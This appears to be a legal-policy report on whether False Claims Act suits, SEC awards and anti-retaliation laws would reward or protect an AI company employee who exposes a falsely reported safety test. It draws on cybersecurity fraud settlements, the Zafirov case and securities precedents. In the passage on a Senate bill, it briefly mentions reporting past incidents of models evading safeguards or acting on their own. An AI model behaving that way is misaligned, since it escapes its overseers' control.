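The Act gives employees a separate claim against an employer that punishes them for trying to stop fraud on the government. Employees who win this claim can get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs, even if they do not win the fraud case.

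Under the test Willett sets out, the employee must show that the Act protected what they did, that the employer knew about it, and that the employer punished them for it. Jackson lost this claim too. The trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged either protected conduct or Ventavia's knowledge of it. The appeals court upheld the dismissal, even though Ventavia had fired her on the day she contacted the FDA.

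The Act protects efforts to stop fraud on the government. Her case shows that raising a safety concern, such as a trial breaking its protocol, may not count as such an effort. An AI engineer who told a manager only that a safety test was unfinished could face the same objection. The engineer would be in a stronger position after also warning that the company was about to bill a federal agency for a finished test.

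### The constitutional challenge

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they had sent false diagnosis codes to Medicare to increase its payments. The government declined to join. In September 2024, Judge Mizelle dismissed the suit, ruling that the Constitution did not allow Zafirov to bring it. No other court had struck down the Act's qui tam provisions.

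The Constitution requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint "officers of the United States". Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer exercises significant government authority and holds a continuing position. Mizelle reasoned that a relator meets both conditions. Relators decide whom to sue and which legal theories to use, and they seek heavy penalties in the government's name. They can appeal without permission, which even a United States Attorney cannot do. Mizelle held that the position is continuing because the "office of relator" exists whether or not anyone fills it, and that Zafirov had in effect appointed herself to it.

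Zafirov appealed, and the Justice Department took her side on this question. They argued that a relator is a private person pursuing a private interest, without significant government authority or a continuing position. They also pointed out that early Congresses passed qui tam laws. The defendants replied that relators had seldom used those laws, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Panel Probes Constitutionality FCA Qui Tam Provisions*.

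On September 1, 2026, the appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, reversed the ruling. Branch's opinion holds that a relator has no continuing position, because the role lasts for one case, pays at most once and cannot pass to another relator. That settled the point, so the court did not say whether relators exercise significant authority. It sent two other arguments back to the trial court: that only the President holds executive power, and that the President cannot supervise relators closely enough to ensure that they enforce the law faithfully.

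The defendants had until October 16 to ask the appeals court to rehear the case and until November 30 to petition the Supreme Court, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Unless they did so or got more time, the trial court makes the next decision. Dinsmore lists two other appeals that raise the same objections, the Janssen case and one in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. Three Supreme Court justices said in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against qui tam. The Court refused in May 2026 to hear a challenge from the drug company Eli Lilly, but that reveals little about its views because, as Baker Donelson's *Biding Time* explains, Lilly had raised the constitutional argument very late.

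The remaining legal dispute depends largely on how much the government controls relators. ArentFox Schiff's *Zafirov One Year Later* describes a case that troubled one Fifth Circuit judge, in which a relator won millions without the government and then took legal positions on appeal that the government did not support. In Jackson's case, by contrast, the government ended her suit over her objections. That kind of control makes the Act easier to defend in court but less useful to an employee whose allegations the government would rather not pursue.

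If the challengers win, the Justice Department could still bring its own suits under the Act. But relators could no longer start them, and suits started by relators accounted for more than three-quarters of the fiscal 2025 total. The SEC's programme should be safe from this objection because the agency brings the case and the whistleblower only supplies information.

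## Cybersecurity cases: rewards for exposing false claims about procedure

Many companies that work for the American government have to follow set procedures for protecting its data, and officials often take their word that they do. In the past few years, employees have won awards under the False Claims Act by alleging that these assurances were false, often without any sign that a hacker had stolen anything. These cases are the closest existing match to a false claim about AI safety testing.

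Cybersecurity cases under the False Claims Act are fairly new. The whistleblower.law article *$11.25 Million FCA Settlement Underscores Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority* counts only two known cases before October 2021, when the Justice Department announced that it would pursue contractors who misrepresent their cybersecurity. In fiscal 2025, nine cybersecurity settlements totaled $52 million, according to Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026). That was less than 1% of the year's total under the Act.

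### Two false scores

Several of the cases concern NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One requirement is to keep protection against malicious software up to date. Defence contractors score themselves against the list and send the result to the Department of Defense. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203.

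In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the real score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 on file for almost a year after that, until three months after the government subpoenaed it. According to JD Supra, the company then submitted a score of 57, and there was no indication that anyone had compromised protected information.

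Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies Kevin Berich, who had sued MORSECORP, as its head of security. The company settled for $4.6 million in 2025, and Berich received $851,000. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists the two scores and the delay among the facts that MORSECORP admitted, though companies that settle usually admit nothing. MORSECORP did not admit knowing in January 2021 that the 104 was wrong, but it had the consultant's figure from July 2022 and could hardly call the old one an honest mistake after that.

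In December 2020, Georgia Tech and its contracting arm reported a cybersecurity score of 98 for the whole campus. The government alleged that the campus had no single IT system to score, and that the 98 described a "fictitious" environment that would never handle defence data. It also alleged that a lab doing sensitive cyber-defence research had failed to install, update or run antivirus tools until December 2021.

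Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, former members of the university's cybersecurity team, brought the suit, and the government joined it in 2024. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* gives their joint award as $201,250. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) calls the settlement surprisingly small.

### The director who would not sign

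Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines for missiles and spacecraft, hired Brian Markus as senior director of cybersecurity in June 2014. A 2013 defence rule required contractors to have 59 security controls in place, and an outside audit in 2014 found that Aerojet met 5 of them. Aerojet then sent the Army and other agencies a table that showed 10 as "in place and compliant". It never explained the difference, according to the trial court's second opinion in the case, *United States of America ex rel. Brian Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings* (2022). One auditing firm broke into the company's network within four hours.

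*United States of America ex rel. Brian Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings* (2019), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, includes Markus's own account. In July 2015 he refused to sign documents saying that Aerojet now met the requirements. He contacted the ethics hotline and filed an internal report, and the company dismissed him in September. He sued about six weeks later.

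The Justice Department declined to join in 2018, so Markus continued alone. He and Aerojet settled on the second day of the trial in 2022. The Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million* reports his share as $2.61 million, or 29%, close to the maximum.

### The government kept buying

Aerojet mainly argued, relying on *Escobar*, that any false statements were not material because the agencies had known about its poor security and bought its engines anyway. This argument had good factual support, since Aerojet had told the Department of Defense and NASA several times that it did not comply, and officials had worked with it on a waiver.

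Judge William Shubb let the case go ahead. In 2019 he had to decide only whether Markus's allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. By 2022 he had evidence from both sides and had to decide whether the case should go to a jury.

His main answer was that Aerojet seemed to have told the agencies only part of the truth. An official may know that a contractor falls short without knowing by how much. One defence representative, relying on Aerojet's letter, believed that full compliance would be "a relatively simple matter". He might well have thought otherwise if he had read the audit, which showed that 54 of 59 controls still needed fixing.

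Aerojet also pointed out that the Department of Defense and NASA had signed new contracts with it after the government investigated Markus's allegations. Shubb replied that the relevant time was when the agencies signed and paid for the earlier contracts, and that the later ones might rest on different facts. He also rejected the argument that the Justice Department's refusal to join the case made the falsehoods immaterial, since the department can have many reasons to decline a case, including a lack of staff. The agencies may never have expected full compliance, but JD Supra quotes Shubb's view that the degree of compliance "still mattered to the government's decision to enter into a contract".

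Finally, Aerojet argued that its engines worked, so the government had lost nothing. An AI developer could say something similar about a model that performs well and has harmed nobody. According to the law firm Hinckley Allen, Aerojet ignored that the government had also paid it to keep missile data on a secure network. Shubb left materiality and the size of any loss to the jury. The parties settled before a jury decided either point, so the case is good evidence only that such a suit can reach trial.

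Steven Mateski alleged in a suit against Raytheon that the company had knowingly departed from the detailed specifications for a satellite weather sensor and had certified compliance anyway. A judge dismissed the suit in *United States of America ex rel. Steven Mateski v. Raytheon Company* (2017), eleven years after Mateski filed it, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal. Shubb explained that Markus's case was different because Mateski had alleged general breaches of terms that the contract labelled mandatory, whereas Markus had identified specific misstatements that allegedly helped Aerojet win its contracts. An employee of an AI company would likewise need to know what the company told officials, as well as which test it skipped.

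### What made the claims provable

Investigators in these cases could check whether the company had done each item on a numbered list, without having to decide whether its network was safe. MORSECORP and Aerojet had also each received an outside expert's report that contradicted what they told the government. The safety auditors that the White House wants frontier AI developers to hire could produce similar evidence, provided that employees can see their findings.

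The contract also has to require the procedure. Markus listed 18 contracts in his complaint, and Shubb set aside 11 of them, leaving seven. The agencies had awarded six of the 11 after the suit began. Shubb excluded the other five because Markus had not shown that they contained the cybersecurity terms, although Aerojet's network was presumably no better when it worked on them.

The company can also write the list itself. Health Net Federal Services, which administered health benefits for military families, paid $11.25 million in 2025. According to whistleblower.law, the Justice Department alleged that the company had failed to follow its own security plan. An AI developer's safety framework is also a plan that the company writes for itself. A federal contract could require the developer to follow its framework and regularly certify that it had. If the framework were specific enough, an employee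 could then expose a false certification much as Berich exposed a false score.

The claims in the case of Illumina, which sold gene-sequencing machines to federal agencies, were less specific. The government alleged that Illumina had neglected security when designing its software and had given its product-security staff too few resources. These allegations would be hard to prove on their own, because people can disagree about how much security work is enough. But the government also alleged that Illumina had falsely claimed that the software met named international and American standards, which investigators could check. Illumina paid $9.8 million in 2025 to settle the case. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that the company denied the allegations and said it wanted to avoid further expense and uncertainty. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to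 Pay $9.8M* puts the share of Erica Lenore, a former director at the company, at $1.9 million.

None of these suits depended on proof that an attacker had broken in. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Justice Department holds that a contractor can be liable without any security breach, because the contractor promised the procedure itself. Aerojet did have a history of break-ins, and a 2013 memo described "huge quantities of data" leaving a network that later became part of the company's.

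### What the insiders received

Three more settlements came in the second half of 2026. Honeywell Aerospace paid just over $2 million for alleged failures on a single network, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). ILC Dover and a sister company, which had contracts with the Army, NASA and the Missile Defense Agency, paid $13 million. Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*, calls this the largest of the recent cybersecurity settlements. The government alleged that the two companies stored sensitive data with an outside cloud provider without proper safeguards and did not keep the required security plans.

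ILC's parent company, Ingersoll Rand, told Starks (2026) that it discovered the problem after buying ILC Dover in June 2024 and fixed it by October (*Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). It admitted no liability. The third company, Johnson Controls, paid $5 million over contracts for building services, according to AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026).

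| Company and year of settlement | Who sued | Settlement | Award | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | Senior director of cybersecurity | $9 million | $2.61 million | 29% |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | Head of security | $4.6 million | $851,000 | 18.5% |
| Illumina, 2025 | Director for platform management | $9.8 million | $1.9 million | 19% |
| Georgia Tech, 2025 | Two members of the cybersecurity team | $875,000 | $201,250 | 23% |
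| Honeywell Aerospace, 2026 | Former employee | $2.04 million | $375,823 | 18% |
| ILC Dover, 2026 | Director of cybersecurity | $13 million | $2.35 million | 18% |
| Johnson Controls, 2026 | Former employee | $5 million | $850,000 | 17% |

At least four of the seven suits came from people whose job was to run or oversee the company's security. Their equivalents at an AI developer are the staff who run its safety tests and those who sign off on them.

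The median award is $851,000. The employee in the first section's example, who needed an expected award of more than $700,000, would have to be over 82% sure of winning an award that size, before paying a lawyer. For an award the size of Markus's, a chance of about 27% would be enough. All seven cases ended in payment, so they provide little evidence about the chance of success.

Settlements can also be much smaller. LOGZONE, a navy contractor, paid $507,144 in June 2026 (Sidley, *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny*, 2026). A relator with a 20% share would get about $100,000.

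Whistleblowers' cases have become shorter. A case against Cisco over vulnerable video surveillance software ran from 2011 to 2019, and one against Aerojet ran from 2015 to 2022. The MORSECORP, Georgia Tech and Illumina cases each took about two or three years. All three defendants settled without a trial, and the Justice Department's greater interest since 2021 may have helped speed up the cases.

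### AI developers as federal contractors

Frontier AI developers now sell directly to the military. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use AI on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Pentagon left out Anthropic. The two were in a dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models.

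Defence contracts that involve protected information have required the NIST SP 800-171 controls since 2017. An AI developer that takes on such a contract and inflates its compliance score can face the same kind of suit as MORSECORP. Such a suit would reward a security engineer who knew about a missing firewall, but not a colleague who knew that a test for bioweapons risk had crashed after 120 of its 200 tasks.

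The colleague's case would depend on the contract and on what the developer had told officials to win it. If the contract required the full test, or the developer had assured the buyer in writing that it had completed the test, the suit could closely resemble Markus's. But the settlements described above all concern the security of data or software, and none involved a statement about a model's dangerous capabilities.

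The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require companies to make more statements that their employees could check. It would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more. They would have to report on their security practices, on who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and on past incidents in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete.

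If a developer left out an incident that its safety team had recorded and then signed the certificate, an employee with the incident log could show that the company had made a false written statement to a government buyer, much like MORSECORP's score. The comparison is weaker for an unfinished capability test, because the reporting duties Vincent describes do not specifically include whether a company completed its safety tests. The Pentagon could ask for that information when writing the detailed rules.

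The possible award in such a case varies widely. Markus asked for at least $2.6 billion, the value of Aerojet's government contracts from 2013 to 2015, according to the National Law Review's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Trial and Settlement*. He argued that the company had won its contracts by deceit, which could make the whole price part of the government's loss. If a developer won a $200 million contract with a false claim about testing, three times the full price would be $600 million, and a 20% share would be $120 million. But Markus settled for about 0.35% of what he had asked for. The same percentage of the $200 million contract would give a settlement of about $700,000 and an award of about $140,000.

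### Where the match fails

No standard like NIST SP 800-171 gives frontier AI developers a fixed list of safety tests and a score to report. They mostly write their own frameworks, often in terms vague enough for managers to defend an unfinished test. Shubb noted that honest mistakes and differences in interpretation do not create liability under the Act. Markus had a written rule and an auditor's count of 5 controls, and he still needed more than six years to reach a settlement.

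A framework also consists largely of promises about the future. A company that wins a contract with a promise is liable for fraud only if the promise was false when the company made it. If a developer intended in January to run the whole test but gave up in March because of a launch date, it did not lie in January. The employee would need to show a later false statement, such as a report to the agency that the test was complete.

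Developers can also usually publish a new version of their own framework without a customer's permission. The defence regulation, by contrast, let contractors use other security measures only if they explained them to officials, and a stricter version in August 2015 required written approval before the government awarded a contract.

The biggest difference is the audience. MORSECORP sent its score to the Department of Defense, whereas AI developers make many of their safety claims publicly, in blog posts and in the reports they publish with new models. A false public claim might still support a whistleblower's case if it helped win a federal contract. Aerojet had argued that its misstatements did not accompany any request for payment, but Shubb answered that obtaining the contract through false statements and then billing for the work was enough. An AI developer's employee could try to use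 Shubb's reasoning if Pentagon officials had chosen a model partly because of its published test results. But the employee would have to show that a passage in a long public report could have influenced those officials, which would be much harder than pointing to a score that the contract required.

A false claim about a model that the government never bought may still have misled the company's investors. Securities law covers false claims to investors and has a separate whistleblower reward programme.

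## The SEC whistleblower programme and statements made to investors

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Securities law covers private share sales as well as trades on stock exchanges, so a developer could break it by lying to a venture capital fund.

To earn the 10–30% award, a whistleblower must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Information is original if it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, and voluntary if the whistleblower provides it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject. The SEC pays awards from a dedicated fund, financed with money from violators, that held about $319 million at the end of September 2025.

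### One tip, from filing to payment

Suppose the developer in the earlier example sells shares using a prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. The prospectus says the company finished its 200-task safety test, but an engineer has logs showing that the run crashed after 120 tasks.

The engineer can stay anonymous only by filing through a lawyer. The engineer signs a form under penalty of perjury, and the lawyer keeps the signed copy and sends the SEC a version without the name. The SEC must learn the engineer's identity before it pays an award, but it does not publish the name.

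SEC staff then decide whether to investigate. If they do, the engineer can explain the logs and name colleagues who saw the crash, which may raise the award. Suppose the developer settles two years later for $20 million.

The engineer still has to apply for the money. The SEC posts a notice of each case with sanctions above $1 million, and anyone who thinks their information contributed has 90 days to claim an award. Staff make a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest, and the commissioners then issue a final order.

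If the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC normally presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30%. This presumption covers sanctions of up to about $16.7 million, so it would not apply to the engineer's case. Instead, the SEC would weigh how important the information was and how much the engineer helped. At 20%, the award would be $4 million.

The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed reporting or was involved in the wrongdoing. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An engineer who wrote up the unfinished run as complete on a manager's orders might receive a smaller award for that involvement.

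Whistleblowers are paid only if the SEC also collects the sanction. In fiscal 2025, one whistleblower who had greatly helped an investigation received no payment with the final order because the SEC had not yet collected anything. Non-payment is a bigger risk with a failed start-up than with a rich frontier AI developer.

The claims process is slow. At the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which runs a similar programme, it takes more than two years on average, according to RegAlert's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026). The SEC announced its largest award, $279 million, in May 2023, and The Wall Street Journal linked it to a bribery case that the telecoms company Ericsson had settled in December 2019. If the engineer's claim took two or three years, the money would arrive four or five years after the tip.

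### Recent awards and staff cuts

Awards recovered somewhat in fiscal 2026 after a very low 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million. *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026* (Randall, 2026) reports about 26,000 tips.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Award recipients | Total awards | Average award | SEC enforcement actions |
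|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 18,000 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million | 784 |
| 2024 | About 25,000 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million | 583 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.25 million | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million | 348 |

The averages depend heavily on a few large awards. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the SEC had awarded about $88 million for the year, including $77 million to three people. Despite the title, the average at that point was well above the 2025 figure, and it looks like a record low only without the three largest awards. The other 22 people whose awards the SEC disclosed received an average of about $500,000. Even a guaranteed award of that size would not persuade the employee in the first section's example.

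In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted whistleblower awards to 48 applicants and issued final denials to 275, a success rate of about 15%. Some of those denied had never given the SEC anything it used, so an engineer whose logs started the investigation would have a much better chance at this stage. Getting the SEC to bring a case is harder than getting an award afterwards.

WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) shows that SEC enforcement actions fell by 40% between fiscal 2024 and 2026. The money the SEC ordered wrongdoers to pay fell from $8.2 billion to about $1.1 billion. Awards usually come years after the tip, so this decline may not fully affect them for some time. Outten & Golden (2026) reports that the SEC's accounts listed $218–655 million in probable future awards, equal to 10–30% of roughly $2.2 billion in sanctions.

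The agency also has fewer people to investigate tips. Its enforcement division lost 18% of its staff in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Shakeup Renews Dispute Over Wall Street, Crypto Enforcement* (2026). In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that the agency would fill staffing gaps (Gillison, 2026).

Atkins has argued that the programme creates "perverse incentives", according to Jacobin's *Trump’s SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026). The SEC denied all 24 award claims that it decided in the last three months of 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But by September 2026 it had made more awards than in either of the two previous years. Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, considers the SEC stingier than it used to be but still sees strong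 support for the programme inside the agency.

The SEC overhauled its enforcement manual in 2026, and WilmerHale notes that recent settlements gave companies meaningful credit for reporting and fixing their own violations. Such credit may encourage a developer to admit that it never finished a test, but it would also tend to reduce the sanction, and therefore the award to the employee whose complaint prompted the admission.

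### Too many tips

Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips it received in fiscal 2025. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that the same pair sent about 14,000 in 2024 and 7,000 in 2023, while everyone else sent about 11,000 in each of those years. Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third in 2025, to about 15,000, while the total rose by about 8%.

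The SEC also receives complaints and referrals from outside the whistleblower programme. Orrick (2026) puts the total for fiscal 2025 at 53,753, nearly 19% more than the year before. The enforcement division had 18% fewer people, so there were roughly 45% more reports per person.

In *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders argue that AI will make the SEC's problem with weak tips much worse. A sender loses nothing by submitting a weak tip, but the SEC has to spend time reading it. AI makes it easy to search public documents for possible violations and write up the results. A company could use it to send tips about its competitors, or to bury the SEC in minor complaints so that investigators take longer to reach the company's own violations.

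A whistleblower who wants an award has to sign under penalty of perjury, so filing a bad tip carries some risk. The SEC can also permanently bar someone who files three or more frivolous award claims, as it did to five people in fiscal 2025. That rule is less useful against a flood of tips, because it penalises frivolous award claims rather than bad tips. Specialist law firms filter out more of the bad tips, because they usually work for a share of the award and so have a strong reason to turn away weak cases.

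Schneier and Sanders see these firms as part of the problem. They say one law practice, led by a former SEC official, won about 20% of all award money through 2022, and worry that overworked SEC staff will rely on tips from familiar lawyers. That reliance might help an AI engineer who can persuade one of those lawyers to take the case, but it would hurt one who files alone.

They made this prediction in October 2024, and tip counts cannot show how many later tips AI helped write. The SEC can use AI too. WilmerHale expects the agency's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to find anomalies earlier and speed up document review.

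A tip that pairs a sentence from a prospectus with the log that contradicts it should stand out from thousands of vague complaints. But the first person to read it has to understand the log, and SEC staff probably have little practice in judging whether a company completed a test for bioweapons risk. Whistleblowers classed only 11% of the fiscal 2025 tips as concerning company disclosures and finances, while more than half concerned market manipulation or fraudulent investment offerings.

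### Reporting inside the company first

Companies have long objected that large rewards give employees a reason to bypass their managers. This matters for safety because a manager who hears about the crash in time can have the last 80 tasks run before the model is released, whereas an SEC case might not end until years later.

The usual reply is that most successful whistleblowers tried their employers first. According to SEC annual reports between 2016 and 2021, roughly 75–85% of the award recipients who had worked for the company had either reported the problem internally or known that their supervisors or compliance staff were already aware of it.

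This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because award recipients are a tiny and unusual group and it doesn't show what they would have done without a reward. It also leaves out employees whose companies fixed the problem after an internal report, since they had no reason to contact the SEC. It does show that many people report internally even when a reward is available for reporting to the SEC.

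The award rules encourage employees to report internally, which is optional but can raise the award percentage. An employee who goes to the SEC within 120 days of an internal report is treated as having contacted the SEC on the date of that report, so a colleague who goes to the SEC in between does not gain priority. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, the employee can get credit for those findings.

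Other rules encourage employees to report to the SEC. Waiting too long can reduce an award, and Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation begins only when the employee reports to the SEC. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the engineer to tell the company and the SEC on the same day.

### Compliance staff and safety evaluators

If a person's main duties are compliance or internal audit, the SEC generally does not count what they learn through this work as original information, which limits their eligibility for awards. The same limit applies to employees of outside firms that a company hires for compliance or internal audit, or to investigate possible violations of law. Directors and executives face a similar limit on what they learn from other people's reports or the company's own compliance process.

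The reason is that a company needs staff who can receive and investigate complaints. Colleagues might stop confiding in a compliance officer who could earn a reward by reporting their information to the government, and the officer might gain by letting a violation grow before reporting it.

A compliance officer can qualify under three exceptions. The first two apply if the officer reasonably believes that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation, for example by destroying logs. The third applies 120 days after the officer reports the problem to a supervisor, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or the board's audit committee. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who had reported a problem internally and gone to the SEC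 after the company failed to act for 120 days.

The rule does not mention AI safety evaluators. It probably does not cover an engineer who designs and runs dangerous-capability tests, because that engineer's main duty is technical research on a model. The engineer learned about the crash by running the test, as a factory engineer might learn that a brake had failed.

The answer is less clear for someone whose job is to check whether the company followed its safety framework. That job resembles internal audit, especially if a law requires the company to follow the framework. The external safety auditors that the White House wants developers to hire could have the same problem, since a company would be paying them to check its compliance.

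For these people, the limit would usually only cause a delay, because they could report internally, wait 120 days and then file. But in that time the developer might release several models, and it would have a chance to work out who was likely to complain. The False Claims Act has no equivalent rule, which helps explain how heads of security such as Brian Markus and Kevin Berich could sue under it. An employee in a similar role with a securities complaint would need legal advice before assuming an award was available.

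### Protection before and after a share listing

Two federal laws protect employees who report securities fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers internal reports but applies mainly to listed companies. Dodd-Frank also covers employees of private companies, but only after they have reported to the SEC.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers | Companies that must file public reports with the SEC, and their subsidiaries and contractors | Private and listed companies |
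| Whom the employee must tell | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC, in writing |
| How the employee seeks a remedy | Complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days | Lawsuit in federal court, usually within six years |
| Compensation for lost pay | Full lost pay with interest | Twice the lost pay with interest |

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank protects only whistleblowers who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, was not covered because he had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, but not to the SEC, before the company dismissed him.

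*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) made Sarbanes-Oxley cases easier for whistleblowers to win. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank's customers. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his reports, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. A jury later awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not required proof that UBS meant to retaliate.

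The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. An employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps employees whose employers blame a reorganisation or poor performance. But in February 2025, 13 years after Murray lost his job, the appeals court overturned the verdict in his case again because of another flaw in the jury instructions.

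Neither law covers every safety complaint. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must reasonably believe that the conduct breaks an SEC rule or one of several fraud laws. An engineer who says only that a test is unfinished may not qualify, as under the False Claims Act, and would be safer adding that the company is telling investors it is finished. The SEC also forbids agreements that stop people from contacting it, and a 2024 complaint accused OpenAI of using them.

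Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company are already publicly listed, so Sarbanes-Oxley applies to them. Anthropic had published a prospectus by early October 2026, according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026). Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion and that trading could start that month. A Next Web story from November, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, suggests that Anthropic had not listed by then.

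If such a company listed its shares, Sarbanes-Oxley would protect an engineer who told a manager about a false claim, but generally only once the company's registration with the SEC took effect, after its staff had written the prospectus. An engineer who notices a false safety claim in a draft prospectus may therefore have no protection under federal securities law for raising it internally, when the company could most easily correct it.

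Listed companies must also publish regular reports, which their chief executive and finance chief must certify. These reports give employees more written statements to check, though the statements may not mention safety tests.

### When a false safety claim is securities fraud

The SEC has to show that a company made a false or misleading statement in connection with the sale or purchase of shares. The statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. For some charges, the SEC must prove that the company knew the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was. For others, it only has to prove carelessness. Unlike shareholders who sue, the SEC does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

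This partly answers Bullock and Arnold's doubt about whether a developer breaks any law by misrepresenting its safety tests in public. If the developer repeats the false results to investors, the SEC could have a case before anything goes wrong.

The SEC has already punished companies for false claims about AI. Its early cases concerned whether the technology worked or existed at all.

| Company and year | What the SEC said was false | Money ordered |
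|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | The investment adviser used clients' data in its AI | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |
| Rimar Capital and two executives, 2024 | It had an AI-driven trading platform | About $524,000 |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | None |

None of these cases reached the $1 million threshold, so none could have produced an award on its own. An employee who exposed any of these claims would have risked retaliation with no chance of payment. Presto paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

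The case of Nate, a shopping app, involved much more money. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did it by hand, and that the true automation rate was essentially zero. The case also shows that the SEC will pursue false AI claims made to investors in private companies such as Nate.

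But Nate's investors were buying a business built on automation, so a false automation rate obviously mattered to them. It is harder to show that a false statement about a safety test mattered, because a developer could argue that its investors cared about revenue and performance and would have bought the shares anyway.

The Boeing case is a better precedent for safety claims. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing publicly called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, it already knew from an internal review that a flight-control system posed a safety problem. After a second crash, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg told the public that nothing had slipped through the certification process, although he knew of evidence to the contrary. The SEC treated this claim about process as misleading to investors.

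In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. A whistleblower whose information led to such a case could receive $20–60 million. The penalty against Muilenburg alone would not have qualified, because sanctions must exceed $1 million. This threshold could matter for AI, since the SEC's current leadership emphasises charges against individuals.

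Boeing's statements followed two crashes that killed 346 people and grounded its best-selling aircraft, so they clearly mattered to investors. An unfinished AI test may have no visible consequences, so the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, is more useful for judging whether a claim about procedure can be material by itself.

SolarWinds posted a security statement on its website, mainly for customers, describing its password rules and its controls on who could access its systems. The SEC alleged that the company did not follow them. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case but allowed the fraud claim about this statement to continue, because investors could also read the website and the company's business depended on customers trusting its security. He rejected claims based on the company's blog posts and press releases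 because their general praise of its security was too vague.

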